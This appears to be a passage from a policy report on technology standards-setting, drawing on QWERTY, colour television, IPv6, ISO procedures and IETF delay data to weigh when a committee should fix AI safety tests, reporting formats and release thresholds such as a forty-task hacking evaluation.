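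David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. In those experiments, retraining typists on a rival keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932, reportedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In a text reposted on Yarchive, Margolis adds that most claims for the Dvorak layout trace back to Dvorak himself, who was the Navy's chief time-and-motion expert when it ran the study.

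Liebowitz and Margolis cite three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, but see no clear advantage for Dvorak in these results. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, replies that an advantage that size would normally win in a competitive market, so something must have prevented Dvorak from winning.

Whether a typist should switch layouts depends on retraining time as well as typing speed. Suppose a clerk types eight hours a week and would need 100 hours to retrain. A layout that saves 5% of typing time would save about 20 hours a year, so the clerk would need five years to recover the time spent retraining. Many clerks would sensibly stay with QWERTY even if they never used anyone else's keyboard. New typists' choices are more informative because they have nothing to unlearn. They still choose QWERTY, so either they don't believe the alternative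 is better or they value using the same layout as everyone else more than saving a few percent of their typing time.

Laboratory experiments haven't resolved the dispute. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between competing platforms sixty times, sometimes after giving the worse one a head start. Their subjects never got stuck on the worse platform, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) replicated that result, but the result disappeared after a seemingly innocent change to the payoffs. A better test would give randomly chosen technologies an early lead in real markets where one technology is clearly superior, but Farrell and Simcoe say in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) that such natural experiments are hard to find.

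The evidence makes it plausible that a slightly worse standard can last for a century, but it doesn't show that people often keep a much worse one. This is only mildly comforting for AI safety, because typists can time themselves, whereas a developer can't easily see which dangerous models its test has missed. Kay's most useful finding for a committee may be that QWERTY was close to the best solution available in 1873 for typewriter jamming. A committee can therefore do good work and still leave behind an obsolete standard if the problem it solved goes away.

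### Colour television and internet addresses

In October 1950 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, approved a colour television system developed by the network CBS. When CBS began commercial colour broadcasts in June 1951, Americans owned more than ten million black-and-white sets, which couldn't show the broadcasts even in black and white without an adapter. Broadcasters gained few viewers by switching to colour, and viewers had little reason to buy a colour set. In October 1951 CBS stopped making sets at the government's request, officially to save materials for the Korean War. In December 1953 the FCC approved a different system, whose broadcasts the old sets could show.

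The FCC could replace the CBS colour standard with little disruption because hardly anyone had bought a CBS set. The Korean War had halted sales, and another two years of them would have left more people with useless sets. The replacement standard stayed in use for more than half a century.

The internet's addressing system is a much harder case. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and engineers could see by the early 1990s that these would run out. The IETF published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, in December 1995. By Google's count, a little under half of its users reached it over IPv6 in 2025, thirty years later.

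A device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. A network operator that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep running IPv4 as well or pay for translation. It bears the cost immediately, while much of the benefit depends on whether other networks switch too, and no regulator could order the whole internet to switch on a given day. Meanwhile, engineers found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made waiting easier.

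CBS colour and IPv6 both struggled because they didn't work with what people already owned. The FCC could drop CBS colour easily because almost nobody depended on it, but a whole industry depended on IPv4 by the time it was running short of addresses. A committee should therefore ask how much people will have built on its standard by the time a fault comes to light. Low adoption would make a safety standard easier to withdraw, but a standard that nobody uses doesn't protect anyone.

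### What holds a safety standard in place

Network effects are fairly weak for AI safety tests. A developer that adopts a better hacking test can use it to detect dangerous models straight away, whatever its competitors do. Comparable scores are useful, but buyers and regulators can make a developer that switches alone much better off by accepting either test. If that raises its payoff in the table from 1 to 6, it will switch without waiting for others.

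The table also assumes that both developers want the new test. Many developers may prefer the old one if it is cheaper or easier to pass, since most of the harm would fall on other people. If buyers and regulators accept either test, those developers can keep using the old one. A shared changeover date solves a coordination problem, but a developer that prefers the weaker test will switch only if someone requires it.

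Certification adds delay even when everyone agrees to change, because auditors have to learn the new requirements and companies have to wait for an audit. ISO and the IEC revised their information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, and certified companies had until the end of October 2025 to move to the new version. A similar timetable for an AI standard would add three years after the committee finished its work. Auditors also have mixed interests in change, because they gain business from a revision but would lose it if a replacement made certificates unnecessary.

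Compliance staff are in much the same position as David's typists. Engineers can often rewrite the software that runs a test in a few weeks. It takes longer to retrain the people who interpret the scores, write the reports and decide whether a model can be released, and longer still to renegotiate contracts that name the old test. Arthur's mechanism also applies, since each year of use improves the software and gives staff more experience for the official test but not for its rivals.

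Test infrastructure makes a wrong standard harder to undo when developers can't reuse it for other tests. A replica of a company's network, with machines for a model to attack, could be used for many different hacking tests. A system that can only run and score the forty tasks becomes useless once the standard drops them. The committee can reduce this waste by asking for general equipment where possible.

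Past results also make a standard harder to replace. Suppose a regulator has five years of scores on the forty tasks and has set its release limit at 30 of them. If a new test replaces the old one, nobody knows which new score corresponds to that limit. Developers can run both tests on the same models for a while, which is a version of what economists call multi-homing, or using two incompatible systems at once. That costs money, and it works badly once every current model solves all forty tasks, so it is better to start the overlap while the old scores still vary.

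Developers that already comply with a standard may also resist changing it. Farrell and Simcoe note that firms typically favour standards that preserve their investments in existing designs. An established developer with a compliance department may even like a costly rule, since a newcomer would have to pay for the same department out of much smaller revenues. Farrell and Simcoe also observe that when performance is hard to measure, people grow more sceptical of interested parties' claims about it. A company that sells a better hacking test may struggle to convince a committee that the test is better, and developers that want to keep the old one can exploit the doubt.

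### Estimating how long replacement would take

*R* is easier to estimate as the sum of the time until people notice the fault, the time a committee needs to agree on a replacement, and the time everyone needs to adopt it. For the forty hacking tasks, a committee might guess half a year, two years and three years, a total of 5.5 years. With the other figures from the earlier example, it should wait to fix the test as a standard. If developers could adopt the new tasks within half a year, without a new round of certification, *R* would fall to 3 years and the committee should fix the test now.

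These guesses will be rough, and members with something at stake will have their own views about them. A few questions make it easier to check the guesses:

- How would anyone find out that the standard is wrong? If every model passes, the scores reveal the problem quickly. If the test overlooks a dangerous ability, the first sign may be an incident.
- Who has to act before a replacement takes effect? The list may include auditors, regulators and customers as well as the committee, and a law that cites the old version can add years.
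- What will people have bought or learned that works only with this standard?
- Can a developer switch to a better test alone, without breaking a rule or losing a customer? If it has to keep running the old test too, who pays?
- Which models could developers run on both tests, so that old and new scores remain comparable?
- Who would lose money from a change, and how many of them sit on the committee?
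- How long did the last comparable replacement take, from the first credible complaint until most users had moved? If members expect to be much faster this time, they should be able to name the step that has become shorter.

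## Estimating how old a standard will be when it is published

After a committee votes to fix its forty hacking tasks, it still has to write the document, consult national standards bodies and hold one or two more votes before it can publish, and AI models keep improving in the meantime. So *p* in the fix-now inequality should be the chance that an early standard is wrong when developers start using it. The same forty tasks might have a *p* of 0.2 if the committee can publish them next month and 0.7 if it needs three years.

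A clause's age at publication is the time since the committee last checked it against the technology. Clauses in the same document can have different ages, and some stay accurate much longer than others. To forecast the age, a committee needs to know how long its procedure allows, how long similar documents took, and how much of that time it spends improving the text.

### From proposal to publication at ISO

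The joint procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) divide the work into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members explore an idea | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each version |
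| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |

To pass either of the last two votes, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

Until October 2026, committees chose between tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, measured from approval of the proposal to publication. An ISO planning chart shows that committees had 12 months to produce the enquiry draft on the 24-month track and 24 months on the 36-month track, with another 12 months on both for translation, voting, comments and publication. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, shows a faster path of about nine months for a project that goes straight to the enquiry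 draft.

In a circular of 1 May, ISO (2026) announced that a single limit would replace the three tracks on 5 October. A project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage and can get one extension of up to 12 months, after which ISO cancels it automatically. The new limit ends when the final text is ready for its vote, whereas the old 36 months ended at publication, so the timeline is stricter, as ISO calls it, only in the automatic cancellation. Staff then have up to 12 weeks to send the text out, and the vote and publication take six weeks each. A project that meets every deadline can therefore be published about 41 months after it started, or 53 months with the extension.

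If the committee picks its forty tasks in the first month and never revises them, they could be almost three and a half years old at publication. The committee can update them after the enquiry vote, but the rules forbid technical changes once the final vote begins. Even the newest clause may therefore be more than five months old when the standard is published.

The 36-month limit doesn't include time that laboratories spend running the same test to see whether their results agree. This exception is sensible for AI tests, but it means that a standard may be more than 36 months old when it is published.

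### How long internet standards have taken

Deadlines make poor forecasts because projects overrun them or fail. The IETF keeps public records of every draft, so researchers can measure how long its documents actually took. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) used records for 5,707 RFCs, the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and much else. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days (more than three years) in 2020.

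The number of drafts before publication rose, and it correlates strongly with the delay. Longer documents don't explain the longer delay, because the median page count hardly changed. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 people in a year also rose, from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter by 2015. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that these discussions may account for some of the extra time, though they don't establish that.

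Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, examined 20 randomly chosen documents. The 17 that did not take a separate route for independent authors needed an average of three years and four months. About two years and nine months of that passed before the working group sent the draft out for wider review. That review took less than four months on average, even though it can involve many specialists, and editing took about as long. APNIC's *The making of an RFC in today's IETF* (2020), written by the co-author of one draft, lists separate reviews by specialists in operations, routing and transport, among others.

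Huitema also drew samples for earlier years. The median was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018, so most of the slowdown happened in the first decade. Huitema warns that samples of 20 are too small for precise statistics, but the 2018 figure is close to what McQuistin and colleagues found with far more data.

A newer estimate is much higher. In slides from early 2024 titled *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, Huston (2024) estimated that an RFC takes six to eight years, around four times as long as 20 years before. Huston doesn't explain how he got this range, and it would mean that the delay had roughly doubled since 2020. The estimate is better treated as a warning that the older figures may be too low than used directly in a forecast.

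Huston also reports that only about one internet draft in five becomes an RFC, which may be the more useful figure. The measured delays leave out the rest, including drafts that a group argued over for years and then abandoned. Many drafts are just one person's idea, so a project that a committee has formally accepted should have better odds than one in five. Still, a forecast for the hacking test should include some chance that no standard appears.

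Delays also vary around the average. A quarter of Huitema's 2018 documents took less than about two years, and another quarter took more than about four. A committee with its own records should apply the same method to its last ten or so projects, counting from the first draft and including projects that failed. Without records, two to four years is a reasonable starting range. The earlier estimate of *R* allowed two years for the committee to agree on a replacement. If agreement took 3.2 years, the 2020 median, *R* would rise from 5.5 to 6.7.

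### Delay that improves the standard and delay that doesn't

Some of this time is well spent. TLS 1.3, which encrypts most connections between browsers and websites, took more than four years. Huitema reports that participants built and tested several implementations, researchers checked the design with formal proofs, and trials on real networks revealed problems when the text was almost ready. Major browsers then adopted it. If the group had published two years earlier, many more people would have faced those problems.

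*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models how a committee can search for too long. Each member sponsors its own technology. In every round, the members pay to take part and may come up with better versions. The member with the best version then makes an offer, which can include concessions such as a cheap patent licence. The search ends only when all the other members accept.

For example, suppose two developers bring their hacking tests to each meeting, and the better test at each meeting is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 100. For each developer, the time a meeting takes is as bad as losing 8 points of quality. If neither minds whose test wins, they should accept the first test that reaches 60, because another meeting would improve on a test of quality 60 by only 8 points on average. The resulting delay is efficient. It lasts 2.5 meetings on average and produces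 a test with an average quality of 80.

Now suppose that the developer whose test wins also gains 60, perhaps because it has already built the software, and that it can't offer the other anything useful in return. The losing developer could win the 60 at the next meeting, so it rejects any test below 80. Agreement now takes five meetings on average. Average quality rises by 10 to 90, but each developer loses 20 to the additional meetings. Simcoe shows that a committee searches for too long only when members have a private stake in winning and the winner gives up more by conceding than the loser gains. If the winner could pay the loser, both would again accept any test of at least 60.

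For a safety test, even the efficient delay in this model may be too long, because the members count only their own costs. If each extra meeting also exposed outsiders to harm worth 20, the best stopping point would drop from 60 to 40, although outsiders' benefit from a better test would raise it somewhat. The model also assumes that members get nothing until they agree. But a developer that does not want a safety standard saves compliance costs while the argument continues, so it has even less reason to settle.

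To test the model, Simcoe used IETF documents from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was rapidly becoming commercial. He measured private-sector participation in each committee and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Because busy committees might be slow for many reasons, he compared standards with IETF documents that describe ideas without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same process, often in the same committee, but companies have less reason to fight over them. He measured how much more the standards slowed down than the other documents as private-sector participation rose.

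Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time taken to develop a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight more months for a typical standard. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where the technology changed faster. This is a concern for AI because it suggests that conflict delays standards most in fields where they also go out of date quickly.

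Simcoe's estimate of the effect of conflict could be too low or too high. Huitema's sample includes a document on network routing that wasn't a standard but still belonged to a very contentious project. If many of Simcoe's comparison documents were like that, the true effect is larger than his estimate. But standards that matter to companies may also need more testing because more people will use them, and some of the eight months could be spent on that useful work. Conflict over who gains probably causes a substantial part of the slowdown, but is unlikely to cause all of it.

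Leaving the choice to the market wouldn't clearly be better. In 1988 Farrell and Saloner modelled a committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred technology, hoping the other gives in first. According to Simcoe's summary, they found that committees are slower than markets but more likely to reach a common standard. That reliability matters a lot for AI safety, because developers have little reason of their own to converge on a demanding test.

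### What would have survived thirteen months

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026. Even the fastest of ISO's three tracks takes longer than the 13 months between those results. A committee that had started on the 24-month track in October 2025 would only just have finished its enquiry draft by then.

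Suppose that committee was writing a standard for agents that do paid work, and that it wrote the following clauses in its first month.

| Clause written in October 2025 | Its condition in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report the number of attempts, the tools and any human help | Still useful |
| Test the agent with the same tools that customers will get | Still useful |
| Use the index's projects as the test | Still useful, because leading models get clearly different scores |
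| Investigate further if an agent scores above 10% | Still works, but covers at least three models instead of none |
| Compare each new agent with the best one from October 2025 | Obsolete, because a score of 3% would beat it |
| Exempt agents from rules on unsupervised work because they fail nearly every project | Wrong, because the best agent succeeds at two projects in five |

The first two clauses don't depend on how capable agents are. The 10% limit does, but the committee set it well above the scores of the time, so it took effect as agents improved. The exemption is the dangerous clause. It would have been a fair description of agents in October 2025, and a committee that took three years to publish could easily have left it in, since reviewers tend to check requirements more closely than the reasons for leaving something out.

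The project list may not be a useful test for much longer. In October 2025 the best agent had odds of 1 to 39 of completing a project, and the odds have since risen by a factor of about 27. If they rose by the same factor over the next 13 months, the score would reach about 95%, and the test would no longer distinguish the best agents from one another. Two scores are far too few for a real forecast, but a committee can do the same rough calculation for each clause that depends on a level of ability, and ask whether the clause would still make sense on the expected publication date.

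### What faster routes cost

Committees can save time by skipping stages. Under the 2026 rules, the chair can leave out the committee stage, which saves at least eight weeks, but ISO/IEC describe that stage as the principal one for considering national comments. A committee can also skip the final vote and go straight from the enquiry vote to publication. This saves only about four weeks by ISO's old planning chart, which allows about 20 weeks for the last steps with a final vote and 16 without one.

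Skipping the final vote gets a standard published sooner but freezes its text earlier, because a draft can go straight to publication only if the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry vote. If a national body points out that new models already solve thirty of the forty tasks, the committee has to choose between fixing the problem and keeping the faster route. At the limits the rules allow, a text that skips the final vote can be 34 weeks old at publication, compared with 24 weeks for one that goes through it.

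These shortcuts can't save much time if ISO committees resemble the IETF, where about 80% of the delay in Huitema's sample came before the wider reviews. Smaller drafting groups target that earlier phase. CEN and CENELEC included both smaller groups and skipped final votes in their October 2025 measures to speed up AI standards. In Simcoe's model, agreement is easier in a smaller group because the winner has fewer members to compensate. But a smaller group also produces fewer proposals in each round, so the best one is likely to be worse.

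Simcoe found that submissions from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A committee in a hurry might be tempted to exclude them, but that would be a serious loss for a safety standard because they are often the only participants who don't sell the product. ISO/IEC require at least four or five countries to supply experts for a new project, but those experts could all come from AI companies.

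The largest saving comes from adopting a document that another organisation has already written. Since October 2026 a new adoption process has replaced ISO's old fast track. An approved outside organisation can submit its document directly to the enquiry vote, provided the document fills a gap in the committee's programme. The national bodies then have little power to improve it. If their comments call for immediate changes, the adoption ends and the document has to go through the normal stages or be dropped. The scrutiny therefore has to happen in the organisation that wrote the text, and a committee should find out who took part there before it counts the months saved. A document that has spent two years in a consortium is also two years old already, however quickly ISO publishes it. (Committees can publish provisional documents faster too, with weaker status.)

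AI could help with drafting, but the IETF's experience suggests that writing isn't the main bottleneck, since delays there more than doubled while documents stayed the same length. Faster drafting won't save much time if members then argue about the draft for two years. AI might help more by sorting comments or checking whether a test still distinguishes current models from one another.

A deadline with automatic cancellation doesn't in itself reduce scrutiny, and for a compatibility standard it should encourage agreement, because everyone loses if the project is cancelled. With a safety standard, a developer that doesn't want a rule can block it by prolonging the argument until the deadline. ISO/IEC's definition of consensus gives some protection, because it doesn't require unanimity and the committee's leaders can move a draft forward over the objections of a few members. They would have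 to do so in time for the project to reach the enquiry stage six months before its limit, or it would be cancelled as well.

Committees can also look for periods when nobody is working on the text. One document in Huitema's sample told developers to stop using two old encryption methods that were possibly broken. The working group took 76 days to reach the first call for wider comments. Approval then took more than ten months, mostly because the IETF's leadership had to decide how to label an older document and nobody was pushing for an answer. The authors' final check, which is supposed to take 48 hours, took another 99 days because one of them was busy with other IETF duties.

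## Choosing what to fix first and how provisionally

A committee that expects to take three years can split its work into several documents and give the parts different statuses. It can define its terms long before it settles the forty hacking tasks, and publish the tasks as a trial that ends on a stated date. It needs to decide which requirements will last long enough to be worth fixing, and how firmly to fix each one.

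### Which requirements last longest

The table ranks six things a committee could fix, from the slowest to age to the fastest.

| Candidate | Example for AI | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A definition of "AI agent" | New systems that fit none of the terms |
| Reporting format | A form for the attempts, tools and refusal settings in a hacking test | A new test condition that changes scores but has no place on the form |
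| Risk management process | A yearly review of each model's risks | Models that change faster than the reviews |
| Measurement method | The forty hacking tasks and the rules for scoring them | Models that solve every task or recognise the test |
| Pass mark | A limit of 30 tasks for release | A new test, or a change in how well defenders can cope |
| Named safeguard | A particular filter that blocks requests for attack code | One published way round it |

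Nobody has measured these lifetimes. The order depends mostly on how much each item assumes about current models. A definition assumes fairly little, while a pass mark assumes that the test works, that a given score means danger and that defenders are as well prepared as before, so it can fail in several ways. Named safeguards come last because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

Vocabulary can still change abruptly, sometimes for political reasons. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that in September the president ordered US agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, and that some were still using "AI" in December. Developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so the word now has two different meanings. Ordinary technical change is easier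 to handle. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning that focuses on AI agents, following editions in January 2024 and March 2025. Most old definitions stay usable when new ones are added, but an obsolete pass mark has to be removed.

Some fairness tests and techniques are among the faster-ageing items. Under the American four-fifths rule, an employer that selects 50% of male applicants should select at least 40% of female applicants, or the gap may indicate discrimination. A language model that writes job advertisements doesn't select anyone, so it has no rates to compare. Researchers can reduce bias in systems that sort people into categories by, for example, rebalancing the training data or correcting the outputs. Roberts and Ziosi explain that bias is much harder to find and reduce in a language model, which writes text and serves many products.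 A more general requirement to look for unfair treatment and record the findings would still apply to language models.

A committee should also subtract the time it needs to publish from the time a standard will stay useful. If a set of hacking tasks stays useful for four years after it is written, developers would get seven months of use from it if ISO took 41 months to publish it, or three and a half years if a consortium took six months. A reporting format that lasts ten years would still be useful for more than six years after ISO published it.

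Reporting formats are probably the best place for most AI committees to start. Vocabulary may last longer, but definitions alone prevent little harm. A good format also produces comparable evidence about the methods and pass marks that the committee may want to fix later. Biologists set a reporting standard in 2001 with MIAME, a list of the minimum information to report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites it as a precedent for AI research.

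### Testing whether a requirement is ready

A requirement that would age slowly can still be wrong from the start. One way to check a measurement method is to give the written text to two laboratories that did not help draft it and see whether they get the same results. For example, both could run the forty tasks on five models.

| Model | Tasks solved, first laboratory | Tasks solved, second laboratory |
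|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 |
| B | 18 | 17 |
| C | 25 | 26 |
| D | 31 | 29 |
| E | 36 | 37 |

The laboratories rank the models identically and never differ by more than two tasks, so the method is good enough for comparing these models. It is too imprecise for a release limit of 30, because model D scores above the limit in one laboratory and below it in the other. The committee could standardize the method now and set the limit later, or require a second test for any model that scores close to 30.

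The laboratories have to work independently. If both download the same software, they may well agree even though the written method is too vague to follow without it. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) describes a similar IETF test, under which a protocol could advance to the second stage only if at least two implementations from different code bases worked together. *The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner) recommends two independent implementations for other information technology standards, as a check that the text is clear and complete. Agreement between laboratories doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing, so the committee still needs to try the tasks on models whose hacking ability is already known.

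Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has produced an example of a failed test. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of the same mechanism in a network that reached contradictory conclusions. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods made the results incomparable. A regulator that had required only "an interpretability analysis" could have received either answer.

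The same paper includes an invented example of how a small choice can ruin a result. Researchers want to know which parts of a model lead it to mark a patient's symptoms as urgent. They give the model an altered description of the patient, restore one part's internal values from the original run, and measure how far the probability of "urgent" returns to its original level. An auditor instead compares the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", and finds that several supposedly important parts contribute nothing or favour "not urgent", although the rest of the experiment was sound. A standard for this method would have to specify which measure to use, and the committee might not realise that until a second team had tried the method.

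Definitions can fail a readiness test too, if they contain numbers that can't yet be measured reliably. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that different measuring techniques then led to conflicting classifications of identical materials. NanoDefine, an EU project that ran from 2013 to 2018, analysed more than 40 techniques and produced validated procedures.

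The other candidates need different checks. Two teams could fill in a reporting form from the same test logs, and two auditors could assess the same company's risk management, to see whether their results match. For a named safeguard, agreement between friendly laboratories is weak evidence that it works. The committee could pay outsiders to attack the safeguard on several models, including one released after the drafting, and leave it out of the standard if anyone defeats it with little effort.

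### Leaving new problems to faster organisations

A requirement may be ready for standardisation and still be a poor subject for a formal committee. Roberts and Ziosi reached this view after 50 interviews about fairness standards for language models. One interviewee joked that some standards writers see every problem as "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Because insiders have a stake in the question, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed users of standards and people in competing organisations as well as standards writers.

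Interviewees thought formal bodies could help, but described problems that are worst for new subjects. Experts agree less about fairness in language models than in older systems, and a formal standard can't pass without consensus. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Some said attempts to include more people had slowed the work, because new members reopened questions the committee had almost settled.

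Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, meaning well-established ones that a general process or management standard can cover. They would leave "leading-edge" specifications, such as new methods for testing models, to consortia and government AI safety institutes, with the traditional bodies as partners. They think that having ISO use its faster procedures instead could weaken the consensus process and would still be slower than using a consortium.

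This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly expert opinion on one subject, fairness, which Roberts and Ziosi don't present as representative of AI standards. People can usually agree on whether a model broke into a computer, but they disagree about what a fair answer is, so a formal committee might produce a hacking test sooner than a fairness test. How much hacking ability is acceptable is more of a political question, and a small technical group has no special authority to settle it, even if it works quickly.

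The faster partners also have their own interests. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's quicker routes for outside documents risk corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny. A consortium of AI companies that writes a specification as ISO's partner has much the same conflict of interest. A formal body could reduce the risk by accepting only specifications whose test results outsiders have reproduced.

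### The case for starting early

If formal bodies avoid new methods, laboratories will develop their own habits, which may be hard to reconcile later. Lan and colleagues therefore want interpretability researchers to start on guidelines now. They accept that early versions will be imperfect, but expect them to show where people disagree. They also argue that guidelines can be useful even though the field changes fast, because some general approaches should outlast particular techniques, much as good programming practice has outlived many programming tools.

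Lan and colleagues' proposal is far from a finished standard. Researchers would debate the guidelines on a shared platform, limit them to minimum requirements and revise them as results came in. Nobody should trust the resulting audit system until people have tested and refined it. Roberts and Ziosi would have little reason to object, because users could change the guidelines at any time and so nothing would be locked in. The platform will also need active users, whom Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited.

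Faveri and colleagues go further, concluding from four case studies that definitions and measurement standards should come early because established systems are much more expensive to reconcile than new ones. Their main example of success is the telegraph. Operators once had to transcribe messages by hand where incompatible national systems met. In 1865 delegates from twenty countries agreed in Paris on common rules, and within a decade direct connections linked Europe's main economic centres.

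They also support this argument with INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive on environmental and geographic data. By then, countries had built separate systems, and technical differences made nearly 30% of environmental datasets unusable for cross-border analysis. But elsewhere they criticise INSPIRE for being too rigid. Its specifications suited static datasets but worked badly with live sensors, so the Netherlands had to build expensive software to connect the two. Spain spent €48 million converting land records, but the results were incompatible with modern cloud platforms.

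INSPIRE settled what its data meant too late and prescribed how computers should store and exchange it too early. A committee could make both mistakes with AI by waiting years to agree on what counts as an attempt at a hacking task, then requiring everyone to use one company's test software. None of the four cases shows what the same standard would have cost at a different date, so the claim that earlier is cheaper is plausible but unproven. The claim is also more convincing for the telegraph, where operators gained from connecting, than for a safety test that developers may prefer to avoid.

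### Publishing a document as a trial

A committee that wants to start early without committing itself can publish a document weaker than a standard. The main types of document differ in who has to agree to them and what happens after publication.

| Document | Who has to agree | What normally happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental RFC (IETF) | The IETF's leadership, for documents from its working groups | Nothing automatic, though a later version may become a standard |
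| Technical specification (ISO) | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote | The committee reviews it after three years |
| Publicly available specification (ISO) | A simple majority of those countries | It becomes another type of document within six years or ISO withdraws it |
| Workshop agreement (CEN) | The participants in an open workshop | It lasts three years, and CEN can renew it once |
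| Zero draft (NIST) | NIST, after public comment | NIST offers it to a formal standards body |

Experimental RFCs can work well when engineers can't choose between two designs. In 2006 the IETF published two rival systems for checking whether an email came from the domain it claimed, SPF and Sender ID, and invited people to see how they performed. In 2012 it reviewed the evidence and found that SPF was widely used and that hardly anyone had adopted the distinctive part of Sender ID. A revised SPF became a proposed standard in 2014. This resembles the experiment in Choi's model, but it took eight years and depended on operators trying the systems on real mail.

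ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, covers the treatment of unwanted bias in AI systems. Roberts and Ziosi question how far it applies to language models, since it doesn't focus on them. So a document can be provisional and still give little guidance on the systems most people are using.

NIST announced its zero drafts in March 2025. For each one, the agency gathers comments on a subject, writes as complete a draft as it can, and submits it to a formal standards body as a proposal. It chose two subjects for the pilot. The first draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), suggests what developers should tell the public about datasets and models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), its templates are meant to make this information comparable and to help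 organisations that can't afford to design their own.

The documentation draft came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September for a revision that it said might be final. The second draft, on testing, was still an outline at the end of July. It will offer a general framework for testing rather than specific methods. NIST is dealing with some of those methods separately, for instance in its draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comments until 22 February 2027. The pilot has therefore reached a reporting format first, as the ranking would suggest, although NIST chose the pilot's subjects based on public comments and to avoid overlap with other projects.

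A zero draft saves time only if it shortens the later debate by more time than it took to write. The first one took sixteen months to reach a public draft, before any formal committee had begun its own process. The committee can then rewrite it. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation draft says that the agency doesn't expect to maintain the text after handing it over, and that it will have no more influence on the standard than a typical contributor.

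### Why provisional internet standards became permanent

The IETF has the longest record of attaching provisional labels to standards. Its 1996 rules, RFC 2026, created three levels. A protocol began as a proposed standard. The IETF told engineers to treat it as immature and not to rely on it where a failure would be disruptive. After at least six months, and with two independent implementations that worked together, it could become a draft standard. After at least four more months, and with widespread successful use, it could become a full standard. The rules also required the IETF's leadership to review any document that had stayed at a lower level for two years, and again every year after that.

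By 2011, according to RFC 6410 by Housley and colleagues, the vast majority of standards-track documents stayed at the first level, and very few had moved up in the previous decade. The yearly reviews had never taken place. RFC 6410 merged the top two levels into one and abolished the reviews, noting that their absence had caused no visible harm.

One obstacle was the rule that a document couldn't normally advance while it depended on others at a lower level. In an early draft of the reform, Housley named this as a major cause of stagnation. If a protocol depends on six others, each with an independent 50% chance of having advanced, the chance that all six have is 1 in 64. Labels could also mislead. Housley (2010) reported that a new proposed standard sometimes replaced a full standard, which left engineers unsure which one to implement.

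Incentives probably mattered more. By the time a protocol qualified for promotion, companies were already selling products that used it. Promotion required a formal report on how well the implementations worked together, and it brought few new customers. Engineers who had learned from using the protocol could work on a new version instead, but substantial changes might require more time at the first level.

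The IETF created its first level, the proposed standard, so that engineers could try a protocol before it was finished. Companies deployed proposed standards because they usually worked and there was often no more mature alternative. Reviewers knew this and became stricter before the first publication, since they might not get another chance to correct the text. As a result, the IETF did most of the work of finishing a protocol before publishing it as a proposed standard. In 2014 it acknowledged that its description of proposed standards as immature no longer fitted them. The stricter reviews may help explain why the median delay in Huitema's samples more than tripled between 1998 and 2018.

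This did little obvious harm to the internet, but flaws in a hacking test are harder to notice than flaws in a protocol. An AI committee that wants its trial to stay provisional should therefore give it an expiry date, as ISO and CEN do for some of their documents, and name the people who will collect the results. It should also ask regulators not to accept a pass as proof of safety during the trial, because developers will treat the trial as final once their licences or contracts depend on it.

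### OSI and TCP/IP

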